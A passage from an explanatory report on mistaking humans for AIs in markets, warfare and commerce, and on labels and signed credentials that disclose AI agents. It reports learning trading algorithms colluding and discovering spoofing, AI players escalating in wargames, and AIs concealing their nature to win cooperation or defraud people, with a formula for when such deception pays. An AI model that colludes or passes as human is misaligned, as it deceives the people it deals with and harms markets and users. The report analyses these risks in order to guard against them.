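N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent traders. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 traders are worth about nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. An anonymous order book hides this, because 100 orders from copies of one program look like the views of 100 people.

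Language models could increase the correlation if many investors ask the same model what to buy, since copies of a model share its faults. Models from different companies may also agree with each other more than people do. In the guessing game, ChatGPT and Claude both chose 50, while the students' choices had a standard deviation of 17. This result comes from asking two old models one question once, so it only illustrates the concern.

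Programs that learn by trial and error can also behave alike in ways nobody intended. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that learn from their profits and found that these traders could collude without agreement or communication, earning more than they would in competition. Learning algorithms can also discover spoofing on their own, and two can learn to coordinate it. A trader who assumes that collusion or spoofing requires a person with bad intentions would overlook both risks.

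People can produce the same problem with simple robots. Bao and colleagues conclude that laboratory markets can reproduce flash crashes when inexperienced participants happen to choose similar strategies.

### Identifiers that only regulators see

Under the European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, firms must flag orders that come from algorithms, and the records kept for regulators identify which algorithm was responsible. Other traders see neither the flag nor the algorithm's identity, so trading stays anonymous.

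India has extended this approach to small investors, many of whom now trade through programs connected to their broker. In February 2025, its regulator SEBI issued rules requiring orders from these programs to carry an identifier from the exchange, so that the exchange can trace them. The rules set stricter requirements for providers of "black box" programs, whose logic users cannot see.

An identifier can help a regulator recognise spoofing by showing that the same algorithm cancelled its offers to buy just after it sold. It can also show how many orders in a crash came from one program. But identifiers would not reveal whether two programs rely on the same language model. Bao and colleagues propose that firms also register an algorithm's code and a description in words, so that regulators can test the algorithm before approving it.

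Showing the identifiers to other traders as well might help them, since Grossklags and Schmidt's participants traded more sensibly when they knew about the program. But a public identifier for each algorithm would let others work out its strategy and trade ahead of it, which anonymity is meant to prevent. A simple "algorithm" flag would avoid this but give traders very little information. When most orders come from algorithms, traders can already assume they are probably facing one, and the flag would not show whether it posts orders or takes advantage of outdated ones.

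### Halts and speed limits

Other measures protect traders whether or not they know whom they are facing. A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 during the day normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Separate limits apply to individual shares.

A halt gives people time to check whether there is a reason for the fall, and gives buyers who were not watching time to return. During the flash crash, an automatic pause stopped trading in E-mini futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover soon afterwards. A single pause is weak evidence that halts work, since the price might have recovered anyway. Ordinary shares kept falling after the futures began to recover, and WatersTechnology reports that regulators wanted halts in the two markets to be better coordinated.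 Regulators banned stub quotes later that year, so market makers now have to keep their offers within a set distance of the current price.

Trading halts can also backfire, because people who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had ended trading early on two days. Traders who rely on being able to sell at any time cannot sell during a halt, when they most want to.

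Speed limits address fast algorithms that exploit outdated orders. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, then fills all matching orders at a single price, so arriving a millisecond earlier brings no advantage. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Aldrich and López Vargas in which participants chose between algorithms that posted orders and algorithms that exploited them, and could pay for extra speed. Compared with continuous trading, fewer participants in batch auctions chose to exploit others, participants spent less on speed, and prices were more accurate and less volatile.

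A speed bump instead delays incoming orders slightly. In an experiment by Khapko and Zoican, cited by Corgnet and colleagues, the delay exempted market-making bots, giving them time to update their prices after news, and it discouraged participants from investing in faster technology. Angerer and colleagues' slow bot corrected inconsistent prices as well as their fast one did and took a third as much money from the people it traded with, which suggests that such delays need not make prices worse.

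## Military encounters with crewed and uncrewed systems

Soldiers, sailors and pilots who misjudge whether another actor is a human or an AI can die or kill people on their own side. Knowing that an aircraft or ship is uncrewed is not enough to settle which it is, because a remote pilot may be steering it, or software, or the two may take turns. How much the difference matters depends on whether the other actor is a friend, an opponent, or an enemy to whom someone is trying to surrender.

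### Fighter pilots and their drones

Air forces are developing drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* reports on one such pairing, which the drone's manufacturer announced in May 2026. A pilot with several drones has to judge each one separately, but Keller and Rice's participants, described earlier, tended to treat a good aid and a bad one as one unit.

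Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested whether fighter pilots do the same. According to *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024), 13 experienced pilots, some retired, flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each scenario, they monitored four drones, reported any odd behaviour and chose one to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included a drone that made errors, so each pilot judged 4 unreliable drones and 20 reliable ones.

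The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the others. The researchers had also given some drones different names and capabilities, expecting this to help pilots tell them apart, but it made no detectable difference.

With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of trust. The task also encouraged pilots to judge each drone separately, because they had to find the faulty one. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication in other settings. Still, the study shows that a loss of trust in one machine does not always spread to others when trained people can see which machine made the error.

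Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* recounts a survey by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald of American troops who direct air strikes. They found that these troops preferred crewed aircraft when ground forces were under fire. Experienced practitioners replied in War on the Rocks that this did not match the combat record, and criticised the survey's methods. People flew American drones remotely at the time, so the dispute was mostly about where the pilot sits.

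### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department. But Patriot batteries also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

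The first victims were the two crew members of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

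The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The missing reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. If, for illustration, IFF failed on 1% of friendly flights, there would be 40 silent friendly aircraft for each enemy missile, and a silent object would have only a 1 in 41 chance of being hostile. If the battery could also check a second code that failed equally often and independently, only 0.4 friendly aircraft per enemy missile would be silent on both, and an object silent on both would have a 71% chance of being hostile. However, the failures might not be independent, because a single power failure could silence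 both.

A flight path like a missile's should also raise the chance that an object is a missile, but only if few friendly aircraft fly that way. The British inquiry found the software's criteria too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

The crew therefore needed what Lee and See call functional specificity. They had good reason to trust Patriot against ballistic missiles, but much less reason to trust it to tell a friendly aircraft from an anti-radiation missile. But they were not solely responsible for the over-reliance. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. The Defense Science Board blamed a largely automatic operating mode that suited heavy missile attacks but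 not skies full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

More human control does not always help. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite this in *What is Human in Judgment?* as a case of under-reliance, in which the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

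### Advice from an AI or an analyst

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people defer more to software than to a colleague, which these incidents cannot show. The study gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants could change their answer after receiving a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

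People switched most often for a well-tested human. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. With an AI adviser, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% in between, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as aversion to AI among novices, over-reliance among people who know a little, and better calibration among those who know a lot. But switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The researchers also randomized whether each recommendation was right, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be. If right and wrong advice were equally common, as the design suggests, the advice contained no information about the aircraft, and a participant who knew this would have ignored it.

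Kahn and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the civilians followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for well-tested advisers as for untested ones, while the civilians hardly responded to how well tested an adviser was. Neither group distinguished much between AI and human advisers.

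The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians were almost guessing, so they had good reason to defer to any adviser they expected to do better. But skill does not seem to explain the whole difference. After adjusting for practice scores and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that civilians would follow wrong advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. They think military education is a likely cause but could not test this, and the two surveys were three years apart.

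The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would be severe under-reliance. This figure is doubtful. It is supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be only half of the easy rounds with AI advice, since the advice was right at random. But the 1,592 and 516 rounds counted are close to the totals for all such easy rounds, about 1,560 and 524. Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, who had no reason to switch.

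### Reading an opponent

A commander who sees an enemy ship come dangerously close has to infer what the enemy intends. Suppose that one in ten enemy ships is hostile and that hostile ships come this close 40% of the time. Peaceful ships come this close 2% of the time if a person is steering, but 20% of the time if software is, because the software's designers allowed smaller safety margins.

| Who is steering | Chance that a ship this close is hostile |
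|---|---|
| A person | 69% |
| Software | 18% |
| Unknown, with each equally likely | 29% |

A commander who does not know whether a person or software is steering a ship has to use the pooled estimate of 29%, which overstates the threat from software and greatly understates the threat from a person. If the commander wrongly assumes a person is steering, they could open fire on a ship that was only following its program.

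NDU Press (2023) distinguishes two ways such encounters can escalate. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act that started it, as when software malfunctions. It is inadvertent when an actor acts deliberately but the other side finds the act more threatening than the actor expected. An opponent who cannot tell which has happened may respond to a malfunction as if it were deliberate.

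*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the bewildered American players saw no point in it. If a human admiral had sent the ship, they might have looked for a message, such as a warning that a full blockade would follow.

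China then began submarine operations that sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and it later shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. These attacks killed nobody, so they may have seemed low-risk to the Chinese side. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then fired missiles at their fleets.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame. Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. During a joint exercise in the game, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China only watched. This signal is easy to miss because a ship looks the same from outside whether or not its defences are fully autonomous.

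### When nobody is aboard

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) suggested that people see attacks on uncrewed systems as less serious than attacks on crewed ones. In the wargame, 28 participants with military experience worked in seven teams of three to five. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams, the aircraft was a remotely piloted drone. For the other three, it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members died.

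None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, all three strike recommendations would have come from the teams that lost a crew once in 35 times. One participant whose team lost a drone summed up its consensus as "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that lost drones still worried about looking weak, and proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force.

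The games could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of the deaths. A survey of 158 American officers addressed this by varying whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. Officers favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

Two incidents in 2015 are consistent with states retaliating less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

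These results concern what was lost rather than who made the decisions, since people fly both Predators and crewed aircraft. They still show why it is dangerous to be wrong about whether an aircraft is crewed. A commander who believes an aircraft is uncrewed may shoot it down as a low-risk warning, relying on the other side's restraint, and then find that it had a crew.

### AI players and the limits of wargames

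If AI systems advise commanders or act for them, an opponent also has to predict what those systems will do. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. There was considerable agreement between the models' choices and the experts', but also significant differences. Those models are now old, and newer ones could be more or less aggressive.

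In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players take the roles of two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. If escalation comes from the model, an opponent trying to predict it needs to know which model it faces, but if it comes from the instructions, knowing the model will not be enough.

A wargame can reveal a misunderstanding that planners had not considered, such as the one-ship blockade, but not how likely it is. RAND ran no comparison game without autonomous systems, so players might have escalated with ordinary ships too. Lin-Greenberg's repeated games provide a comparison, but he cautions that wargames are not predictive and that players may take more risks when the stakes are not real. Researchers can run a language model through a scenario thousands of times, but this only measures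 more precisely how that model responds to that scenario.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", the military counterpart of the flash crash. Evidence from wargames makes such a war plausible but cannot be used to estimate its probability.

### Surrendering to a drone

A soldier who surrenders to a drone relies directly on the enemy. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers surrendered to an American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns. Since 2022, Ukraine has published instructions telling Russian soldiers how to surrender to drones. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in an assault that used only drones and ground robots.

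People were operating the machines in those cases, but a soldier on the ground cannot be sure that someone is. Some drones now use software to follow a target after an operator has chosen it, even when jamming cuts the radio link, and these drones may look no different from others. An operator who was watching a minute ago may therefore be unable to intervene now.

A surrender succeeds only if someone or something sees the soldier's signal, recognises what it means, and is able and willing to stop the attack. Suppose a soldier who surrenders has an 80% chance of surviving if a person is watching and a 10% chance if nobody is, and a soldier who does not surrender has a 45% chance. Surrendering is then the better choice only if the chance that a person is watching is above 50%. Soldiers who overestimate that chance may expose themselves to a machine that cannot respond. Those who underestimate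 it may fight on when an operator would have spared them, which also endangers the other side.

A human operator may show no mercy. In May 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine's Kherson province were crimes against humanity. The drones sent live video, so their operators could see whom they were attacking. A soldier who knew whether they faced a human or an AI would therefore still not know how reliably it would show restraint.

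The law protects people who surrender, whatever weapon they face. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking someone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, if they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection. Lawyers can disagree about what these rules require when nobody is watching and the weapon's software does not recognise a surrender. They may argue that commanders must not use such a weapon where they can expect people to surrender, or that commanders' duty depends on what they could reasonably have known when they launched it.

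There is also disagreement about when a surrender is effective. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* says it must be genuine, clear and unconditional, and the other side must be able to accept it. A drone cannot take a prisoner by itself, although operators have used drones to guide surrendering soldiers to troops who can. The operator also relies on the soldier, who might be pretending to surrender to attack whoever comes to collect him.

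### Why labels are harder in war

Labeling every uncrewed system would help some of these people, but armed forces have strong reasons not to do it. Labels would show an enemy which ships and aircraft it could attack without killing anyone. In another wargame Lin-Greenberg reports, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft when it was a drone. If the labels also identified the software, an enemy who knew how that software behaved could exploit that behavior, as some drivers exploit the caution of automated cars.

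Enemies would also have little reason to believe such labels. The laws of war permit ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information, but they forbid perfidy, which includes killing or injuring an enemy by pretending to surrender or to have some other protected status. Making an uncrewed warship look crewed would probably count as a lawful ruse, because having a crew gives a warship no special protection.

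The red cross works as a label because it marks people and places that both sides must spare, and misusing it to kill is a war crime. A signal meaning "a person is watching and can accept your surrender" might work for a similar reason, since both sides gain when soldiers surrender without a fight. But it would need to switch off when the operator lost contact with the system, and soldiers would soon stop believing it if anyone used it to lure them into the open.

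### Signals between friends and rules between rivals

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems avoid informing the enemy by using encrypted replies that only friends can produce. A valid reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence may come from an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. IFF also does not reveal whether a person or software is in control.

After the Tornado's loss, the British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that cockpit warnings cover every type of failure. Both measures let a crew know when their aircraft can no longer be identified. The Tornado's crew had procedures for flying without IFF but did not know they needed them. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which give a battery evidence that does not depend on a transponder.

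Rivals can agree on how their forces will behave, even though they will not share secret codes. A 1972 agreement required American and Soviet ships to keep clear of each other, avoid simulating attacks and signal certain manoeuvres. Such rules can work without labels, since an observer can see whether a ship keeps its distance without knowing who is steering. If software followed the rules as dependably as people do, the reliability gap would be small, and the commander in the earlier example would have less need to know whether the ship was crewed. The rules help less once fighting starts, because both sides then benefit from deceiving each other.

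States have also made promises about the role of people. By October 2024, nearly 60 had endorsed a political declaration on military AI. Kahn and colleagues note that it calls for training that reduces the risk of automation bias. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises can shape expectations, but neither country can readily check them by inspecting the other's software.

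A hotline lets one government ask another whether it intended an attack. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. The government that answers may lie, or may not yet know why its own system acted as it did, especially after losing contact with it. A call also takes longer than the minute the Patriot crew had, so a hotline is more likely to prevent retaliation for a mistaken attack than to prevent the attack itself.

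## Labels that say who is an AI

A navy gains by hiding whether a warship has a crew, but most shops and banks have much less to lose by saying that an agent is an AI. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states now require many such labels. With a true label, people don't have to guess whether an actor is an AI or a human. The label also changes how they treat the actor, which gives some actors a reason to hide what they are and others a reason to pretend to be what they are not.

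### What a label can correct

Labels let people act on what they believe about AIs and humans separately, instead of on a pooled estimate, so the benefit depends on whether those beliefs are right. Suppose that 80% of the clerks in the boiler example are AIs. The AI clerks are right 98% of the time and the human clerks 90%, and customers gain an average of £0.60 by relying on an AI but lose an average of £1.00 by relying on a human.

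| What customers know or believe | Customers rely on | Average gain per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, accurate pooled estimate | everyone | £0.28 |
| Labels, accurate beliefs about both kinds | AIs only | £0.48 |
| Labels, but they think AIs are right only 90% of the time | nobody | £0 |
| Labels, but they have the two figures the wrong way round | humans only | −£0.20 |

Every label in the table is true, but customers in the last two rows would do better without them. Customers use the label to decide which belief to apply, but it gives them no evidence for that belief. Customers in the third row also would not discover their mistake, because they never act on an answer.

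### How people treat a partner labelled as an AI

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested whether people choose differently when they know that an AI is deciding. Of their 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five short games for money, and the other 647 tried to tell which decisions came from an AI. In some games, ChatGPT decided on behalf of one player, who still received the winnings. The researchers combined each person's choices into an index of how much those choices raised the players' payoffs. The index averaged 0.69 when people knew that a human was deciding and 0.65 when they knew that ChatGPT was.

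A third group did not know whether they faced a human or an AI, because their partners could secretly hand decisions to ChatGPT. Their index was 0.71, not significantly different from the 0.69 when partners were known to be human. They expected many partners to use ChatGPT, and partners did so 41% of the time. If they had averaged their treatment of humans and AI in that proportion, the index would have been about 0.67. They seem to have treated unknown partners as human.

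The index hides large differences between the games.

| Game | Choice | Towards a human | Towards ChatGPT | How ChatGPT played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Sent money, hoping for some back | 74% | 62% | Returned little |
| Stag hunt | Cooperated | 76% | 70% | Always cooperated |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated | 56% | 49% | Always cooperated |
| Coordination | Named the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | Rarely named it |
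| Ultimatum | Average offer out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | Accepted lower offers than people did |

In the stag hunt, a player who cooperates earns 8 if the partner also cooperates and 1 if not, while a player who holds back earns 5 or 4 respectively. Cooperating therefore earns more on average if the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. ChatGPT always cooperated, so the 30% who held back each lost 3 units through under-reliance. In the trust game, the label shifted people toward the better choice, since ChatGPT was a poor partner to send money to.

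The lower offers and the defections in the prisoner's dilemma may not be prediction errors. Someone who correctly expects the partner to cooperate earns 8 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. A player who cared less about fairness to an AI would also make lower offers and defect, although a real person bore the loss. The experiment gave no feedback between games, so participants could not learn how ChatGPT played. The ChatGPT version was from early 2023, and a current model might play quite differently.

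Being labelled an AI can cost people money even when no AI is involved. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision, and players did not know how they were labelled to the others.

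In groups with both labels, players shown as AI earned £0.725 a round and players shown as human £0.879, a gap of about 18%. Players shown as AI were included in somewhat fewer agreements (83.5%, against 88.2%), but 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they did join. The difference began with the opening offers, in which a player shown as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4.

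The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. One possible reason is that once an "AI" accepts 3 points, its opponents have no reason to try offering 4. Describing the AI as acting for a human did not clearly help either. The gap was £0.160 when the instructions presented the AI as independent and £0.148 when they presented it as someone's delegate. People who send an AI to negotiate for them may therefore get worse terms because of the label, however skilled the AI is.

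An older experiment suggests that the penalty may persist even after many interactions with the same partner. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner, either a person or a learning algorithm called S++. The researchers told half of the participants the truth about their partner and the other half the opposite.

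The algorithm drew more cooperation than people did, but only from participants who thought it was human. Cooperation was about ten percentage points lower when they knew it was a bot. The label made no clear difference in the first round, but a difference appeared by the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far, and lasted for the rest of the 50 rounds. The researchers told another 190 participants that people tend to do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this had no effect.

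The bot's own learning may have helped the penalty last. S++ lowers its expected payoff when partners defect, and as that figure falls, it tries less often to reach mutual cooperation. Participants who defected because they distrusted the labelled bot thus made it somewhat less cooperative.

### Why the label matters in some experiments and not in others

In many of these games, a person can treat an AI worse without thinking it less reliable. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to separate how people treat an AI from how reliable they think it is. It combines 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human partner or an artificial one that performed equally well.

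| Response | Difference when the partner was artificial (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Rating the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Saying that they trust the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Taking risks that depend on the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

Because the AI and human partners performed equally well, people should have relied on them equally, and on average they did. But they rated the AI partners as less competent and were much less generous to them. Errors in both directions may have cancelled out in the risk-taking average, since results varied across its 18 studies more than chance would explain. The competence gap was large only when the partners looked different, as a robot and a person do. When they looked the same, it shrank to 0.17 and was no longer significant. An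 "AI" text label may therefore lower people's opinion of an actor less than a robot body does.

For a label to affect behaviour, people must also be able to treat the labelled actor differently. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, 236 people played in groups of three humans and one program, which was labelled either as a human or as an AI. Each member could put up to 100 tokens into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among all four. Players saw only the total. The label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens, but players couldn't give the AI less without also giving the other two humans less. If people would hold back 12 tokens from an AI they met alone, they might hold back about 4 when only one of their three partners is an AI, and the experiment could barely have ruled out a difference of that size.

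Whether a label helps also depends on whether bots and humans behave differently and whether people can observe the difference. Identity icons improved people's choices in the partner game described earlier, where bots returned far more than humans did and selectors could see this. In the bargaining experiment, people were behind both labels, so players had no real difference to discover. In the 50-round game, each participant had only one partner and could not compare a bot with a human. This interpretation draws on several experiments that differ in many other ways, and no single study has varied all of these conditions together.

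Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether society should let bots hide that they are bots when this leads to better cooperation. People can't consent to this case by case, because a bot that asks for permission to pass as human has already revealed itself. They would have to agree to a general policy, which the researchers compare to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen. The comparison is weaker where bots and humans differ in reliability. The screen hides a musician's sex, which has no bearing on how well they play, but whether a caller is a bot may be good evidence of whether it can keep a promise. A rule that let helpful bots pass as human would also make it easier for harmful bots to do so.

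### When hiding and faking pay

If people penalise an actor for being labelled as an AI, whoever uses the AI has a reason to remove the label. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players handed 38% of their decisions to ChatGPT when their partner would know and 41% when the partner would not, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants also rated secret delegation as slightly more appropriate than open delegation. A business can have a much stronger incentive. The loan company's chatbot made about four-fifths fewer sales when it said at the start of a call that it was a chatbot.

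Suppose an actor gains G by showing a false label or leaving out a true one. The deception costs c to carry out, and with probability q someone detects it and imposes a penalty F. Compared with honesty, the expected profit is G − c − qF, so deception pays if

G > c + qF

If detection also takes away the gain, the left side becomes (1 − q)G, which makes deception less attractive.

Players shown as AI in the bargaining game would have gained about £0.15 a round by appearing human. If appearing human cost nothing and other players detected it 5% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed £3, or 20 times the gain, to make it unprofitable. If they detected it 50% of the time, a penalty above £0.30 would be enough. Labels that others can check can therefore be enforced with much smaller penalties.

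The same formula applies when being labeled as AI is an advantage. A company may want customers to think that software drives a car or that no employee reads their messages, or it may want investors to think that it has automated its work.

### Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves

A car's turquoise lamp is meant to light up only while the car is driving itself. Smith's *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* describes cars from more than one manufacturer on display in a Chinese shopping mall. They had turquoise lights on their bumpers and mirrors but offered only partial automation (Level 2).

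Anyone who sees a person playing a video game behind the wheel needs to know whether that person should be driving. Smith's concern is that people cannot learn this from a lamp that is sometimes lit when the car is driving itself and sometimes when the person should be driving. In a hypothetical city, 100 cars are driving themselves, all with the lamp lit, and 1,900 are on Level 2, which requires an attentive driver. If 5% of the Level 2 cars show a similar lamp, that adds 95, and almost half of the city's turquoise lamps are on Level 2 cars.

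Smith had seen few such lamps on the road, but by 2026 they were common in China, where drivers called them "little blue lights". A Beijing owner quoted by Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, said that at a red light he sometimes saw three or four cars around him with their lamps lit. The lamps signalled that driver assistance was on, but their colour was nearly the same as one used for a different message. Some people inside the cars also misread the lamp and thought that the carmaker was responsible for any accident while it was lit, although at Level 2 the driver remains responsible.

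The lamps may have attracted buyers, but they also caused problems on the road. According to Sixth Tone, the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute warned that other drivers were more likely to cut off or tailgate cars with the lamps, and that the lamps caused glare at night. The warning about other drivers fits the evidence that some drivers exploit cars they expect to brake.

Caixin's *China Bans Assisted Driving Indicator Lights Amid Safety Concerns* (2026) reported on 31 July that carmakers could no longer fit the lights to new models. The change seems to have come through the approval process rather than a new law. Internet Info Agency's *New MIIT Rules Restrict Viral EV Features* (2026) reported that new models with the lights stopped passing approval on 27 July. The same agency reported on 30 July that no authority had explicitly banned the lights, although blue exterior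 lights already broke the national lighting standard. California allows Mercedes' lamps, but only under an experimental permit for studying how other road users respond.

### AIs posing as people, and people posing as AIs

Fraudsters have the strongest reason to fake being human. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee mistook the fakes not just for humans but for particular people with authority to order the payment. A label that said only "human" would therefore not have justified relying on them.

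AI changes the formula mainly by lowering c. A phone fraud that succeeds once in 10,000 calls and brings in £2,000 each time earns an average of £0.20 per call. A human caller who costs £2 a call would lose money, while an AI that costs £0.05 a call would make a profit if the expected penalty were below £0.15 a call. A legal duty to disclose does little here, since people already committing fraud will ignore it. It can even help them if it leads the public to assume that any caller not identified as an AI is a person.

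Suppose that 40 of every 100 partners on a chat service are AIs and that 36 of those carry a label. The other 4 are mixed in with 60 humans, so an unlabelled partner has about a 6% chance of being an AI, far lower than the original 40%. A user could reasonably relax with unlabelled partners. But the 4 unlabelled AIs are unlikely to be typical. If they left off the label in order to cheat, a user who relaxes around them is relying on the least reliable AIs on the service.

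People pose as AIs for different reasons. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing it by hand. An investor who believes such a claim expects costs to stay low as the business grows, but they rise when contractors do the work. Customers may share private details with what they think is a machine, as one tester of Meta's calling agent did.

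### Signed credentials for AI agents

A digital signature is much harder to fake than a sticker, a lamp or a sentence in a chat, all of which are easy to copy. It relies on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check that a signature came from the matching private key. For example, a bank could use signatures to check an AI that calls on behalf of a customer, Ana.

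1. Ana proves her identity to an issuer that the bank trusts, such as a provider of digital identity wallets, and states what her agent may do.
2. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the issuer.
3. The issuer writes a credential. It states that the holder of this key is an AI agent acting for Ana, which may arrange repayments of up to £200 a month until 31 March. The issuer signs the credential with its own private key.
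4. When the agent contacts the bank, the bank sends it a random number. The agent signs the number and returns it with the credential.
5. The bank checks the issuer's signature on the credential and the agent's signature on the number. It also checks that the credential has not expired and that Ana has not withdrawn it.

The random number stops a thief from replaying a recording of an earlier successful check. If all the checks succeed, the bank knows that the issuer vouched for this key and that whoever is contacting the bank controls it. The bank then has good reason to let the agent arrange a repayment of £150 and to refuse one of £300.

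The bank does not know whether an AI is producing the words, because Ana, or someone who has stolen her agent's key, could be typing them. It also does not know which model is running unless the credential names one and something else, such as secure hardware, confirms it. The credential also does not show how often the agent makes mistakes.

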